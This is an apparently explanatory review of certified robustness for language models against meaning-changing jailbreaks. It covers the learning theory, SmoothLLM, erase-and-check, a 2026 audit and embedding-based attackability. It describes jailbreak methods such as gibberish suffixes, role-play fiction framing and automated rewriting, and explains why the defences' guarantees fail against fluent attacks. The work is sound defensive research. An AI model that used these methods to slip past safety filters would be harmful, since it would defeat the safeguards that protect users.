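# Robustness guarantees for language models against attacks that change meaning

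## What a robustness guarantee says, and why distance limits fail for language

A robustness guarantee is a proved limit on how often a computer system fails when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most such guarantees come from research on programs that classify images, and most assume that an attacker can change an input only a little. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take ordinary text as input. An attacker can write anything, and a single added word can reverse what a text means. The guarantees for images therefore do not apply to language models, and researchers have had to look for others.

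### Prompts, refusals and attacks

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It starts from a prompt, the text supplied by a user or another program. The model computes a probability for every token that might come next, picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The same prompt can therefore lead to different responses. Developers train models to answer most prompts and to refuse some, such as a request for help with a burglary. Many also place a filter in front of the model, a second program that reads each prompt and labels it "allow" or "block". Much of the theory concerns filters and other classifiers, because it is easier to decide whether a label is right than whether a page of free text is.

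*Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines jailbreaks as text inputs that get past a model's safeguards and produce harmful content. Suppose a model refuses the prompt "Explain how to get through my neighbour's locked door." A surface attack keeps the request but alters characters or tokens, often by appending a gibberish string found by computer search. If the string is removed, the model refuses again. A semantic attack is fluent text that works through its meaning. For example, the attacker might ask for a chapter of a crime novel in which an old burglar teaches an apprentice, and this prompt has no separate string to remove.

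Some semantic attacks preserve the prompt's meaning. For example, "What is the way past the locked door of the house next to mine?" calls for the same response as the original prompt. Other attacks change the meaning. "How do locksmiths open a door when the owner has lost the key?" is a different request, so someone has to decide separately what the right response is.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour, while the elicitation probability is the chance that the model's sampled output for a given prompt shows it. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.001 looks harmless, but an attacker who submits it 1,000 times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

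### Guarantees about average error

Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, has long had guarantees for inputs that nobody chooses maliciously. A filter gives each prompt x a label h(x), which may differ from the correct label c(x). Prompts arrive at random from a distribution D, which represents the usual mix of what people send. The filter's error is the probability that h(x) ≠ c(x) for a prompt from D. A generalisation guarantee uses a sample of n prompts to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error on new prompts is at most ε. The failure probability δ allows for an unrepresentative sample.

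In the simplest case, developers run a finished filter on n fresh prompts, and it labels all of them correctly. If its true error rate were above ε, it would label each prompt correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all n with probability below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). Setting this bound equal to δ gives n = ln(1/δ)/ε. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, 300 prompts are enough to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%.

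The calculation is no longer valid when developers use the same prompts to choose the filter, because given enough candidates, one will fit the sample by luck. The VC dimension measures how easily a class of filters can fit a sample this way. A class shatters a set of prompts if, for every way of labelling the set, some filter in the class gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, the filters that block every prompt longer than some number of words shatter any single prompt, since the limit can be set to block or allow it. But they can't shatter a pair, because any such filter that blocks a five-word prompt also blocks a ten-word one, so their VC dimension is 1.

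*Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (Montasser, 2023) restates the classical theorem that a hypothesis class is learnable to any accuracy, under any data distribution, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension divided by the allowed error ε.

All of this concerns an average over D and assumes that future prompts come from the same D as the sample. An attacker can send prompts that are atypical of D.

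### Guarantees about the worst case, and the ball around an image

To bring the attacker in, theorists attach to each input x a perturbation set U(x), the set of inputs that the attacker may substitute for x. Robust risk is the probability, over a random x, that some member of U(x) makes the system err. In Montasser's version, with y for the correct label of x, the formula is

robust risk(h) = Pr[ some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y ].

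An input x counts as a failure if the classifier gets any member of U(x) wrong, even if U(x) holds a billion inputs and the classifier gets all the others right. If U(x) contains only x, robust risk is ordinary error.

For images, the standard choice of U(x) is a distance ball, which contains all inputs within a fixed distance of x. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and a common rule lets the attacker change each number by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, so a value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Such changes are barely noticeable to people but can fool a classifier. Andriushchenko's lecture slides, *AI Safety and Alignment Group*, show a photograph that a model labels as a cat with 92% confidence and, after a tiny change, as a vending machine with 99% confidence.

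A certificate rules this out for a given photograph. It is a proof that the classifier's behaviour stays within a stated limit for every input in a stated set. Here, the limit is that the label stays "cat". One way to prove this is to bound how steeply the classifier's scores can change. Suppose "cat" leads the next best label by 0.4, and moving every pixel by at most r (with brightness running from 0 to 1) can shrink that lead by at most 10r. Then no change below 0.04 per pixel can overturn the label. Since 8/255 is about 0.031, the label stays "cat" across the whole ball, and this can be proved without checking each image in it.

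Rando and colleagues explain that the community adopted the ball as a proxy for visual similarity, because replacing the image of a cat with one of a dog would not be an interesting attack. They call robustness within the ball necessary but not sufficient, because a real attacker may ignore pixel limits, for example by sticking a label on a traffic sign. The ball did give researchers a precise problem on which to compare methods, but Rando and colleagues consider even that problem largely unsolved.

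### Where the ball fails for text

The number of changed words, the obvious distance for text, is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. Film reviews, which *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021) uses as examples, show why. Inserting one word turns "the movie was good" into "the movie was not good", so even the smallest ball contains a review with the opposite verdict. "An enjoyable thriller" expresses much the same opinion as the original but shares no words with it, so reaching it takes four edits (three replacements and a deletion). Four edits can also turn "the movie was good" into any other text of four words or fewer, so a ball wide enough for the paraphrase also contains "cancel my train ticket". Measuring distance between embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to texts so that similar meanings lie close together, does not solve the problem, because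 "good" and "bad" often lie close together too, as La Malfa and Kwiatkowska note.

The certificate for the cat photograph also depended on small steps, which text doesn't have. No word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". Embeddings do allow small steps, but almost every point in that space corresponds to no word. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that, as a result, a misclassified point that no attacker could type can stop the certified region from growing, even when the classifier handles every real word nearby correctly.

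Checking the real texts one by one is impractical because the number of possible texts multiplies with each position. A 20-word prompt with ten options for each word has 10^20 versions, and a computer checking a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to check them all. If each of 20 positions can hold any of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 versions.

Numbers this large affect both attackers and evaluators. Theorists often assume an attack oracle, a procedure that returns a successful attack on an input whenever the perturbation set contains one. Methods that follow the slope of the model's error come reasonably close to this for image classifiers. For language models, Rando and colleagues judged automated search to be close to random search, and reported that people writing attacks by hand still found worse failures than automated methods did. So a failed search for jailbreaks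 is weak evidence that none exist.

The remaining problem is that the formula for robust risk compares h(z), the label the filter gives the new input, with y, the correct label of the old one. That is fair if every member of U(x) has the same correct label, as every slightly altered photograph of a cat does. Attacks that change meaning don't meet this condition. "Which household cleaners must I never mix?" is a safety question, and a filter should allow it. "Which household cleaners should I mix to poison someone?" differs by a few words, and a filter should block it. Under the formula, a filter that does both fails, even though both of its labels are correct.

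Rando and colleagues add that a jailbreaker has no original prompt to stay close to, since a harmful response is harmful whichever prompt led to it.

### Error as a wrong answer and error as a changed answer

The fix is to count an attack as successful if the system's answer at the new input z differs from the correct answer, h(z) ≠ c(z). The rival definition counts any change from the prediction at the original input x, h(z) ≠ h(x). Suppose one classifier of film reviews labels "the movie was good" positive and "the movie was not good" negative, while another ignores the word "not" and labels both positive. Adding "not" is then a successful attack on only the second classifier under the first definition, but on only the first classifier under the rival definition.

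Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found both definitions in use, along with Montasser's intermediate version, which compares h(z) with c(x). All three agree when the classifier is right on the original inputs and the correct label is the same throughout U(x). Photographs within a small ball roughly meet both conditions, but outside such cases the choice of definition matters a good deal.

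*On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even, so flipping any one digit changes the correct label. Under the intermediate definition, even the correct rule has a robust risk of 1, the worst possible score. Both groups of researchers prefer to compare the model's output with the correct answer at the new input.

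That choice requires knowing c(z) for texts that nobody has written yet, and a training sample does not supply it. Gourdeau and colleagues turn this into an impossibility proof. Suppose that the correct label is either the first digit of the string or the second, and that these two digits always agree in the data. Then no sample, however large, is enough to determine which rule is correct. If an attacker flips one of the digits, the rules disagree, and any answer the classifier gives is wrong under one of them. Its robust risk, averaged over the two possibilities, is therefore at least one half.

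They extend the argument to every nontrivial class of rules, showing that no learner with a reasonable number of random examples succeeds for all distributions, even against an attacker who can flip only one digit. A similar problem can arise with prompts. If every harmful request in the training data is also bluntly worded, we cannot tell from the data whether a filter has learned to detect harm or bluntness. If it has learned to detect bluntness, an attacker can get past it by writing politely.

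For language models, people also disagree about c. Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition and that researchers commonly use another language model to judge the outputs, which has errors and weaknesses of its own. A theorem that mentions c(z) assumes that c is well defined, but in practice it is fuzzy.

Recent work still defines robustness by counting changed predictions because this avoids these drawbacks. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, uses the definition to prove a bound. Let R be the share of inputs for which the system's decision stays the same throughout a ball around the input, and let V be the probability that a random attack on a random input produces an undesirable output. Then V ≤ 1 − R. The proof assumes that the system never produces undesirable outputs on unattacked inputs, so a successful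 attack must change the decision. If the attacked input lies in the ball, the original input is one of those whose decision does not stay the same, and these make up a share 1 − R of all inputs.

The guarantee holds only if the attack stays inside the ball. Maloyan states that jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions planted in material that a model reads) leave it, and offers only a curve fitted to observed attacks for both. Existing certificates for text defences have the same limit. For example, *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) shows that under semantic attacks, the certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that takes a vote over randomly altered copies of a prompt, falls back towards the undefended case.

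### Ten wrong prompts in a million

Without a ball to limit the attacker, the obvious alternative is to let the attacker write anything. Suppose only 1,000,000 prompts exist, users send each of them equally often, and a filter labels 10 of them wrongly. Its average error is 10/1,000,000, or 0.00001, which is excellent by most standards. A test on 1,000 random prompts would find a mistake only about 1% of the time. To confirm an error rate this low with 95% confidence, developers would need to test about 300,000 random prompts and find no mistakes.

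Now let U(x) be the whole set of prompts for every x. Whichever prompt is drawn, the attacker can replace it with one of the ten that the filter gets wrong, so the robust risk is 1. Fixing nine of the ten mistakes leaves it at 1, and fixing all ten brings it to 0. Because no value in between is possible, robust risk now measures only whether the filter is perfect.

The other definitions do no better when the perturbation region is the whole space. If an error is a changed prediction, every filter that allows some prompts and blocks others has a worst-case error of 1, even a perfect filter. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that if an error is instead a mismatch between h(z) and c(x), the classifier with the lowest risk gives every input the same label. A filter that blocks every prompt would be such a classifier, but it would be useless.

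A useful guarantee therefore has to give something up. Some limit the attacker by means other than distance. With the same filter, if each of the ten wrong prompts belongs to the perturbation sets of only 100 prompts, the attacker can reach a mistake from at most 1,000 starting points, and robust risk is at most 0.001.

The system can also abstain, meaning that it declines to classify or answer. A filter that abstains on 1,000 prompts, including the ten it would misclassify, makes no errors but turns away 0.1% of ordinary traffic. It is hard to choose the 1,000 without knowing the ten, and Montasser's thesis includes a theorem on this problem for test inputs that an attacker chooses freely.

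A weaker option is to test against a sample of attacks. If the attacks come at random from a fixed source, such as a program that generates jailbreaks, the calculation for average error applies again, so 300 attacks without a success support the conclusion that attacks from that source succeed less than 1% of the time. This result does not extend to an attacker who works differently.

Finally, a guarantee can bound something other than error. The model would still make the ten mistakes, but a proof might show that no prompt can raise the probability of some dangerous text in its output above a stated level. The value of that guarantee depends on the level and on how well the list of dangerous texts covers what people fear.

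### The questions that the Alignment Project poses

Andriushchenko's slides list as an open question what a meaningful guarantee would look like for a language model, given that guarantees are possible for small changes to images. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has put more specific versions of this question to researchers through its Alignment Project, an international fund. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund began in July 2025 and had reached £27 million by the time it announced its first 60 grants. AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* has a part on worst-case robustness, including several questions on which the institute knew of no prior work.

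One question is how to bound the probability that a jailbreak still succeeds against a model instructed to criticise and check its own output. The agenda suggests two tools. PAC-Bayes bounds are generalisation guarantees that weaken as training moves the model further from a starting point fixed before anyone saw the data. Compression bounds weaken as the model takes more bits to describe. Both would normally give a probability over some distribution of prompts, so an answer would have to specify whose prompts it covers. For the filter with ten mistakes, the probability of a mistake is 0.00001 for ordinary users and 1 for an attacker who can find the mistakes.

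AISI also asks how much harm a system's mistakes can cause, from a typo in a hospital discharge note to a hundredfold overdose, given assumptions about the attacker's power. If an attack string is discovered after release, AISI asks how much extra data or how large a change to the model would provably rule it out without retraining from scratch. For prompt injection, AISI proposes treating the attack as a perturbation in a space of prompt features and bounding the number of malicious examples needed to force a given error rate. This approach would again rely on a distance, now between feature vectors, and the bound would only be as good as the match between that distance and meaning.

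## Certified text defences tested against fluent attacks

In autumn 2023, two groups published defences for language models, each with a proof. The proofs rely on assumptions about the attack instead of limiting the attacker to a small change. SmoothLLM's proof assumes that an attack stops working once a few of its characters change, and the proof for erase-and-check assumes that the attack is a short string at the end of the prompt. Gibberish suffixes found by computer search roughly meet both conditions, but fluent attacks may meet neither. An audit in August 2026 tested the defences against fluent attacks.

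### SmoothLLM

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a technique from image classification. The classifier labels many copies of a photograph, each with different random noise, and the most common label becomes the output. Two nearly identical photographs produce nearly identical collections of noisy copies, so the share of copies given each label cannot differ by much. If 95% of one photograph's copies are labelled "cat", "cat" will also be the most common label for every photograph close enough to it, regardless of how the classifier works internally.

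Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) had a different reason for voting in *SmoothLLM*. They found that gibberish suffixes are fragile. They studied suffixes from Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a program that searches for a string that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two openly available models. Randomly altering 10% of the characters in each suffix brought the success rate below 1% for some kinds of alteration.

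SmoothLLM makes N copies of the incoming prompt. In each copy, it replaces a fixed share of the characters, chosen at random, with random characters. It draws them from the whole prompt because it has no way to detect whether there is an attack suffix or where it begins. The model answers every copy, and a judge program marks each answer as harmful or harmless. If more than half are harmful, SmoothLLM returns one of the harmful answers. Otherwise it returns a harmless one.

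The theorem concerns suffixes that are k-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least k of the suffix's characters have changed and works if fewer have. Let the prompt have m characters, of which m_S belong to the suffix, and let SmoothLLM alter M characters in each copy. The probability α that a single copy defeats the attack is then

α = Σ (from i = k to the smaller of M and m_S) [C(m_S, i) · C(m − m_S, M − i) / C(m, M)] · β(i),

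where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The part in square brackets is the probability that exactly i of the M altered positions lie in the suffix. The factor β(i) is the probability that at least k of those i positions really change, since a random replacement is sometimes the same character as before. The copies are independent, so the defence succeeds with the probability that a coin with bias α lands heads in at least half of N tosses.

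In a prompt of 200 characters, suppose the last 100 are the suffix, each copy has 10 altered characters, the alphabet has 100 characters and k = 2. A copy fails to stop the attack if none of the ten alterations lands in the suffix (probability 0.0008) or only one does (0.0085). Replacements that repeat the old character add about 0.0008 to the probability of failure, so α is about 0.99. With ten copies, the attack succeeds only if at least six fail to stop it, which happens about twice in ten billion attempts. Robey and colleagues print C(M, i) in the formula where C(m_S, i) belongs. As printed, the formula would give an α near 0.0005 in this example.

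Now let k = 20. The attack fails only if 20 of its characters change, but SmoothLLM changes ten in the whole prompt. The sum would run from 20 to 10, so it has no terms. The theorem requires k to be no larger than M or m_S, so it gives no guarantee here. The definition of k-unstable implies that the attack succeeds on every copy, and therefore in the vote.

More noise would help. With 60 altered characters, at least 20 would almost always land in the suffix, but 30% of every ordinary prompt would be random characters. Robey and colleagues found that even altering 5% of characters, with 20 copies, lowered Llama 2's score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

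Fluent attacks make this trade-off worse. A request for a crime novel in which an old "burgler" teaches an "apprentise" means the same as one spelled correctly. The request has no suffix, and if we treat the whole prompt as the suffix, k is very large, because the attack fails only when the text becomes unreadable. Noise strong enough to stop the attack would also make ordinary requests unreadable.

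Character noise still stops some fluent attacks. Robey and colleagues also tested PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting a request until the target complies. The theorem doesn't cover these rewrites, but SmoothLLM reduced their average success rate on four models from 53% to 21.25%. In the same comparison, it reduced GCG's success rate from 23.75% to 0.75%.

### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) presents erase-and-check, which filters prompts before they reach the model. It runs the filter on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d deleted tokens. If the filter flags any of these texts as harmful, erase-and-check blocks the prompt.

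Suppose an attacker adds six gibberish tokens to "Explain how to get through my neighbour's locked door", and d is 10. The sixth deletion leaves exactly the original request. If the filter flags that request on its own, erase-and-check blocks the attack, whatever the six tokens are. This is the whole proof of the theorem, which holds for harmful prompts P from any distribution and any suffix a of at most d tokens:

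Pr[erase-and-check blocks P + a] ≥ Pr[the filter blocks P].

The certificate can be computed without running any attacks, by testing the filter on plain harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues found that Llama 2, used as the filter, flagged 92% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained on other AdvBench requests, flagged all 120 test requests. That result supports an error rate below about 2.5% on similar requests, with 95% confidence.

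With 21 runs of the filter, erase-and-check covers every possible suffix of up to 20 tokens, which are far too many to check one by one. This works because a single flagged text is enough to block the prompt. The rule can be this strict because an attacker wants a harmful prompt to look safe and gains nothing from making a safe one look harmful. Kumar and colleagues show that a version which blocks only when the filter flags a majority of the texts, as in smoothing, could certify suffixes of at most half that length.

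Deleting tokens also raises the risk of false alarms. "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, but deleting its last few tokens leaves "How do I kill". To limit such mistakes, the researchers told Llama 2 to pass short, incomplete requests and trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts. In the suffix tests, the Llama 2 version then accepted at least 97% of safe prompts, and the DistilBERT version at least 98%.

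Kumar and colleagues extend the proof to attacks elsewhere in the prompt. For one inserted block, the method tries deleting each block of up to d tokens. For scattered tokens, it tries deleting each combination of up to d tokens, and the number of combinations grows very quickly. Allowing for six scattered tokens took DistilBERT 28 seconds per prompt, even though the safe prompts in the dataset averaged about 14 tokens.

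The theorem treats the suffix as noise, even when it carries meaning. For example, a user might write "Explain how to get through my neighbour's locked door; he has collapsed inside." Most people would want the model to help. If the filter flags the first half on its own, erase-and-check blocks the whole prompt, which is a success under the theorem. The theorem, like the standard formula for robust risk, applies the original prompt's correct label to the prompt with the suffix added.

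The crime-novel prompt causes the opposite problem. Deleting tokens from its end never uncovers a plain request for burglary instructions, because the prompt does not contain one. The theorem is still true, but it does not cover this case.

### The audit of August 2026

In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested how the defences perform when their assumptions don't hold. They gathered 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and added some of their own, covering role-play, invented personas, paraphrases and hypothetical scenarios. They ran the prompts on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion parameters.

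Before looking at the results, they wrote down what they should see if each theorem failed. Under SmoothLLM, α should fall to about zero, so that the vote does no better than the undefended model. Under erase-and-check, the success rate should be the same however much of the prompt is deleted, and all shortened versions of a prompt should get the same verdict.

The table gives the attack success rate in per cent.

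| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 43 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean | 13.33 | 15.17 | 13.16 |

The average results matched the predictions. SmoothLLM, with ten copies and 10% of characters altered, did slightly worse than no defence, and erase-and-check made almost no difference. Its success rate was 13.16% whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt (about 40, 118 and 198 tokens on average). In each of the 1,800 runs, the shortened versions of a prompt were either all safe or all unsafe, so deleting half the text never exposed a harmful request that was hidden in the other versions.

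However, the means depend on very few models. Four of the six refused every prompt even without a defence, so the defences had nothing to improve. The evidence that a defence fails to help therefore comes from Phi-4 and Granite, and SmoothLLM's results on these two differ in direction, with a rise on Phi-4 (p ≈ 0.03) and a fall on Granite (p ≈ 0.32). Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy suggest that random characters disturb the wording that triggers Phi-4's refusals while leaving the meaning intact. This is plausible, but they tested 30 model-defence pairs without correcting for multiple comparisons, so a p-value of 0.03 is weak evidence of a real rise.

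The erase-and-check results are more puzzling. The published method can only block prompts, so it cannot make a model answer one it would otherwise refuse. Yet DeepSeek-R1 went from no successful attacks in 100 without the defence to a success rate of 11% with it, a large increase to attribute to random sampling and judging errors. The audit also reports 283 runs in which every shortened version of the prompt was unsafe, and counts 91 of them as jailbreaks that the defence missed. If "unsafe" means that the filter flagged the text, the published algorithm would have blocked all 283. The audited version may therefore differ from the original.

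These problems matter most for the small differences. The audit gives good reason to doubt that either defence offers much protection against prompts like these, but much less reason to believe that SmoothLLM makes models more dangerous.

The judge was Llama Guard 3, a language model trained to classify unsafe content, and three people checked a minority of its labels. The attack prompts were already in circulation, and nobody had tuned them against SmoothLLM or erase-and-check. This makes the results for Phi-4 and Granite more worrying, because an attacker who studied the defence could probably do better. It also makes the refusals by the other four models less reassuring, because a model that refuses every well-known jailbreak may still comply with new ones.

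SmoothLLM's earlier success against PAIR does not contradict the audit, because the two tests used different models and prompts from different sources. PAIR tunes each rewrite to a target within a few attempts, so the rewrite may depend on particular wording. Prompts that people copy from one forum to another have to work in many settings, so they may still work when more of their text is altered. Neither experiment tests this explanation.

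An obvious fix is to use rewrites instead of random characters. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) does this by applying meaning-preserving transformations, such as paraphrases and summaries, and combining the results. The method has no certificate for jailbreaks. In the audit, attacks against it succeeded 16% of the time on average, more often than with no defence. A good paraphrase of the crime-novel prompt is still a request for the crime novel, so a more faithful rewrite keeps more of the attack.

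### A probabilistic condition for SmoothLLM

Even gibberish suffixes do not quite meet SmoothLLM's condition. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) altered k characters in GCG and PAIR attacks on Llama 2 and Vicuna. As k increased, the success rate declined gradually and did not drop to zero at any particular value. For GCG on Llama 2 with random replacements, they fitted the curve 0.292·e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which levels off at a success rate of about 1.3% as k grows.

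They therefore replace k-unstable with (k, ε)-unstable, which means that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k suffix characters have changed. The new lower bound on α is (1 − ε) times the probability that at least k altered positions fall in the suffix. In the 200-character example with k = 2 and ε = 0.05, α drops from 0.99 to about 0.94. The vote over ten copies still fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, so the guarantee remains strong even if a few attacks survive.

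A realistic k requires altering more characters. The Llama 2 curve first falls below 5% at k = 6. With ten altered characters, only about 37% of copies have six or more alterations in the suffix, and the guaranteed success rate of the vote falls to about 26%. Altering 20 characters raises the guaranteed rate back above 99.9% but adds more noise to ordinary prompts.

Another problem is that Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from a curve that averages over many suffixes, while the condition applies to each suffix separately. Suppose that under any amount of character noise, one suffix in 20 always works and the other 19 always fail. The average success rate is 5%, but the resistant suffix succeeds in every vote. An attacker who found that suffix would keep using it, and a certificate with ε = 0.05 would be wrong about every prompt that contained it.

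The new condition does not require an attack to break as completely, but the proof still splits the prompt into a request and a suffix, and k still cannot exceed the number of altered characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra measured PAIR and found that it tolerates more alterations than GCG. However, the formula applies to a separate suffix, which a PAIR rewrite does not have, and they leave an extension to semantic changes for future work.

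### Noise-augmented alignment

In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop both assumptions about the attack and return to the original form of smoothing. Their defence hides a random part of the user's tokens from the model, checks whether the remaining text calls for a refusal, and repeats this with different tokens hidden. It never hides the developer's instructions or the formatting around the user's text. Models perform poorly on fragments of text, so the researchers first train the model on prompts with tokens hidden in the same way, which they call noise-augmented alignment tuning.

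Suppose the user's text has n tokens, of which the model sees s, and an attacker replaces r of them anywhere in the text. The probability that none of the r replaced tokens is among the visible ones is

ρ = C(n − r, s) / C(n, s).

In those cases the model receives the same input as it would without the attack, so its verdict is the same. In the remaining share of cases, 1 − ρ, the attacker might control the verdict. The winning verdict can therefore lose at most 1 − ρ of the vote, and its rival can gain at most that much, so the original verdict is safe if its lead exceeds 2(1 − ρ). This argument works for any model and requires no assumption about how fragile the attack is.

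Cheng and colleagues' theorem requires a lead above 1 − 2ρ, but their proof requires a lead above 2 − 2ρ. Their algorithm also uses the weaker requirement. At their preferred setting, the model receives 70% of the tokens, so the probability that it doesn't receive a single replaced token is ρ = 0.3. The theorem then requires a lead above 0.4, while the proof requires one above 1.4, which is impossible because no lead can exceed 1.

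The stated theorem is false. A counterexample is a model that refuses a harmful request unless the input contains one particular trigger word. Without the trigger, the model always refuses, so the lead is 1. If the attacker replaces one token with the trigger, 70% of the samples include it, and the model complies in most samples.

The certificates reported for this setting, which cover 14 to 15 replaced tokens on average, therefore do not follow from the proof. Certifying even one token requires ρ above one half, so the model must receive less than half of the text. If it receives 10%, the proof can cover up to six replaced tokens in a long prompt, provided the vote is nearly unanimous. But Cheng and colleagues report that the model then scores 34.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 67.9% when it receives 70% of the text.

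Even a corrected certificate would not cover semantic attacks in general. It limits the number of replaced tokens, so it again defines a distance ball, which matches meaning poorly. The proof also compares the two texts position by position, so inserting a word at the start shifts everything after it and nearly every token counts as replaced. The crime-novel prompt shares few tokens with the blunt request, so no ball of useful radius around one contains the other.

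The measured results look better than the certificate. With 70% of the tokens visible, the success rate of AutoDAN, which evolves and paraphrases jailbreak prompts, fell from 72.1% to 1.5% on Llama 3. The success rate of TAP, which has another language model write the attacks, fell from 68.9% to 0.8%. But the baseline model lacked both the extra safety training and the vote, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the training alone.

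## Measuring change of meaning with embeddings

One possible fix for the distance ball is to measure distance between embeddings instead of counting altered characters or tokens. The attacker may then write any text whose embedding is within a set distance of the original's. Embeddings sometimes place words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", close together, so the value of this fix depends on how often that happens and how it affects the guarantee.

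### One embedding for the budget, another for the response

In *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) study classifiers that turn a text into a vector and then compute a label from it. They call the classifier's own embedding the target. A separate embedding, the proxy, measures how much a paraphrase differs in meaning from the original, and the attacker may use any paraphrase within proxy distance η of the original. A good attack moves the target vector a long way while barely moving the proxy vector.

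Text has no small steps, so the theory replaces rewriting with something smooth. A rewrite becomes a list u of q numbers, each giving the size of a change in one direction of rewriting, and u = 0 is the original text. Near u = 0, both vectors move almost in proportion to u. The target moves by J_M u and the proxy by J_P u, where J_M and J_P are matrices of derivatives. With A = J_MᵀJ_M and B = J_PᵀJ_P, the squared distances are uᵀAu for the target and uᵀBu for the proxy, and the attacker's problem is to

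maximise uᵀAu subject to uᵀBu ≤ η².

The best u uses the whole budget, because a longer u moves the target further. Shifting budget between directions cannot improve it, so the gradients of uᵀAu and uᵀBu are parallel, and Au = λBu for some number λ. Multiplying by uᵀ gives uᵀAu = λη², so the attacker wants the solution with the largest λ. The values of λ for which Au = λBu has a nonzero solution are the generalised eigenvalues of the pair (A, B). Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the largest one, λ*, the local attackability index. The target can move by at most η√λ*.

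Suppose a text can be rewritten in two directions, more technical wording and a different word order, with A = diag(9, 1), B = diag(1, 4) and η = 0.1. A unit of technical wording moves the target by 3 and the proxy by 1, while a unit of reordering moves them by 1 and 2. The squared ratios of target to proxy movement are 9 and 1/4, so λ* = 9 and the largest displacement of the target is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The attacker reaches it by using the whole budget on technical wording. Using the same budget on word order moves the target by only 0.05.

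The index does not depend on which coordinates describe the rewrites. It is infinite if some rewrite moves the target without moving the proxy. In their experiments, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari add a small constant to B to prevent this.

### From a moved vector to a changed label

A vector can move a long way without changing the label. In the simplest case, the classifier computes a score wᵀe + b from the target vector e, and the sign of the score decides the label. Only movement along w matters. If w has length 1 and the text's vector lies at distance γ from the boundary where the score is zero, the attacker can change the label exactly when

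η√Σ > γ, where Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w.

To continue the example, let J_M = diag(3, 1) and γ = 0.2. If the classifier uses only the first coordinate of the target vector, Σ is 9, so the score can move by 0.3 and the label can flip. If it uses only the second, Σ is 1/4, so the score can move by only 0.05 and the label is safe. Since Σ never exceeds λ*, showing that η√λ* ≤ γ would prove safety for any w. Here η√λ* is 0.3, which is more than γ, so this test fails even for the safe classifier.

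The smallest budget that flips the label is Z = γ/√Σ, which is about 0.07 for the vulnerable classifier and 0.4 for the safe one. These formulas are exact for the straight-line approximation. A real network's maps are curved, so a certificate needs an extra margin that grows with η².

Several theorems extend Z from one text to a population of texts. For a fixed classifier and n random texts, with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured share of texts with Z below η differs from the true share by at most √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for all budgets η at once. With 190 texts and δ = 0.05, this limit is about 0.1. Developers who choose w using the same texts need a bound that holds for every w, and the VC dimension in that bound grows in proportion to the number of coordinates in the target vector. With 768 coordinates, and assuming the bound's unspecified constant is 1, keeping the difference within 0.1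 would require more than a million texts.

The share of texts with a low Z measures how often answers change, so a paraphrase that corrects the classifier's mistake counts as a successful attack. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore also bound a version of robust risk. They subtract η√Σ from the margin by which the classifier favours the correct label, and count a text as a failure if the result is zero or less.

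### The index on financial news

The experiments used FinBERT, a language model that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. Sentence-BERT, which embeds whole sentences, served as the proxy. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari drew 200 sentences on which all human annotators had agreed and kept the 190 that FinBERT labelled correctly.

Two methods made rewriting smooth. The first replaces each token with a blend, such as 99.99% "rose" and traces of every other token, and u changes the blend. The second generates real paraphrases, with a median of 35 per sentence, and u changes how their vectors are mixed. The second method worked for 185 sentences.

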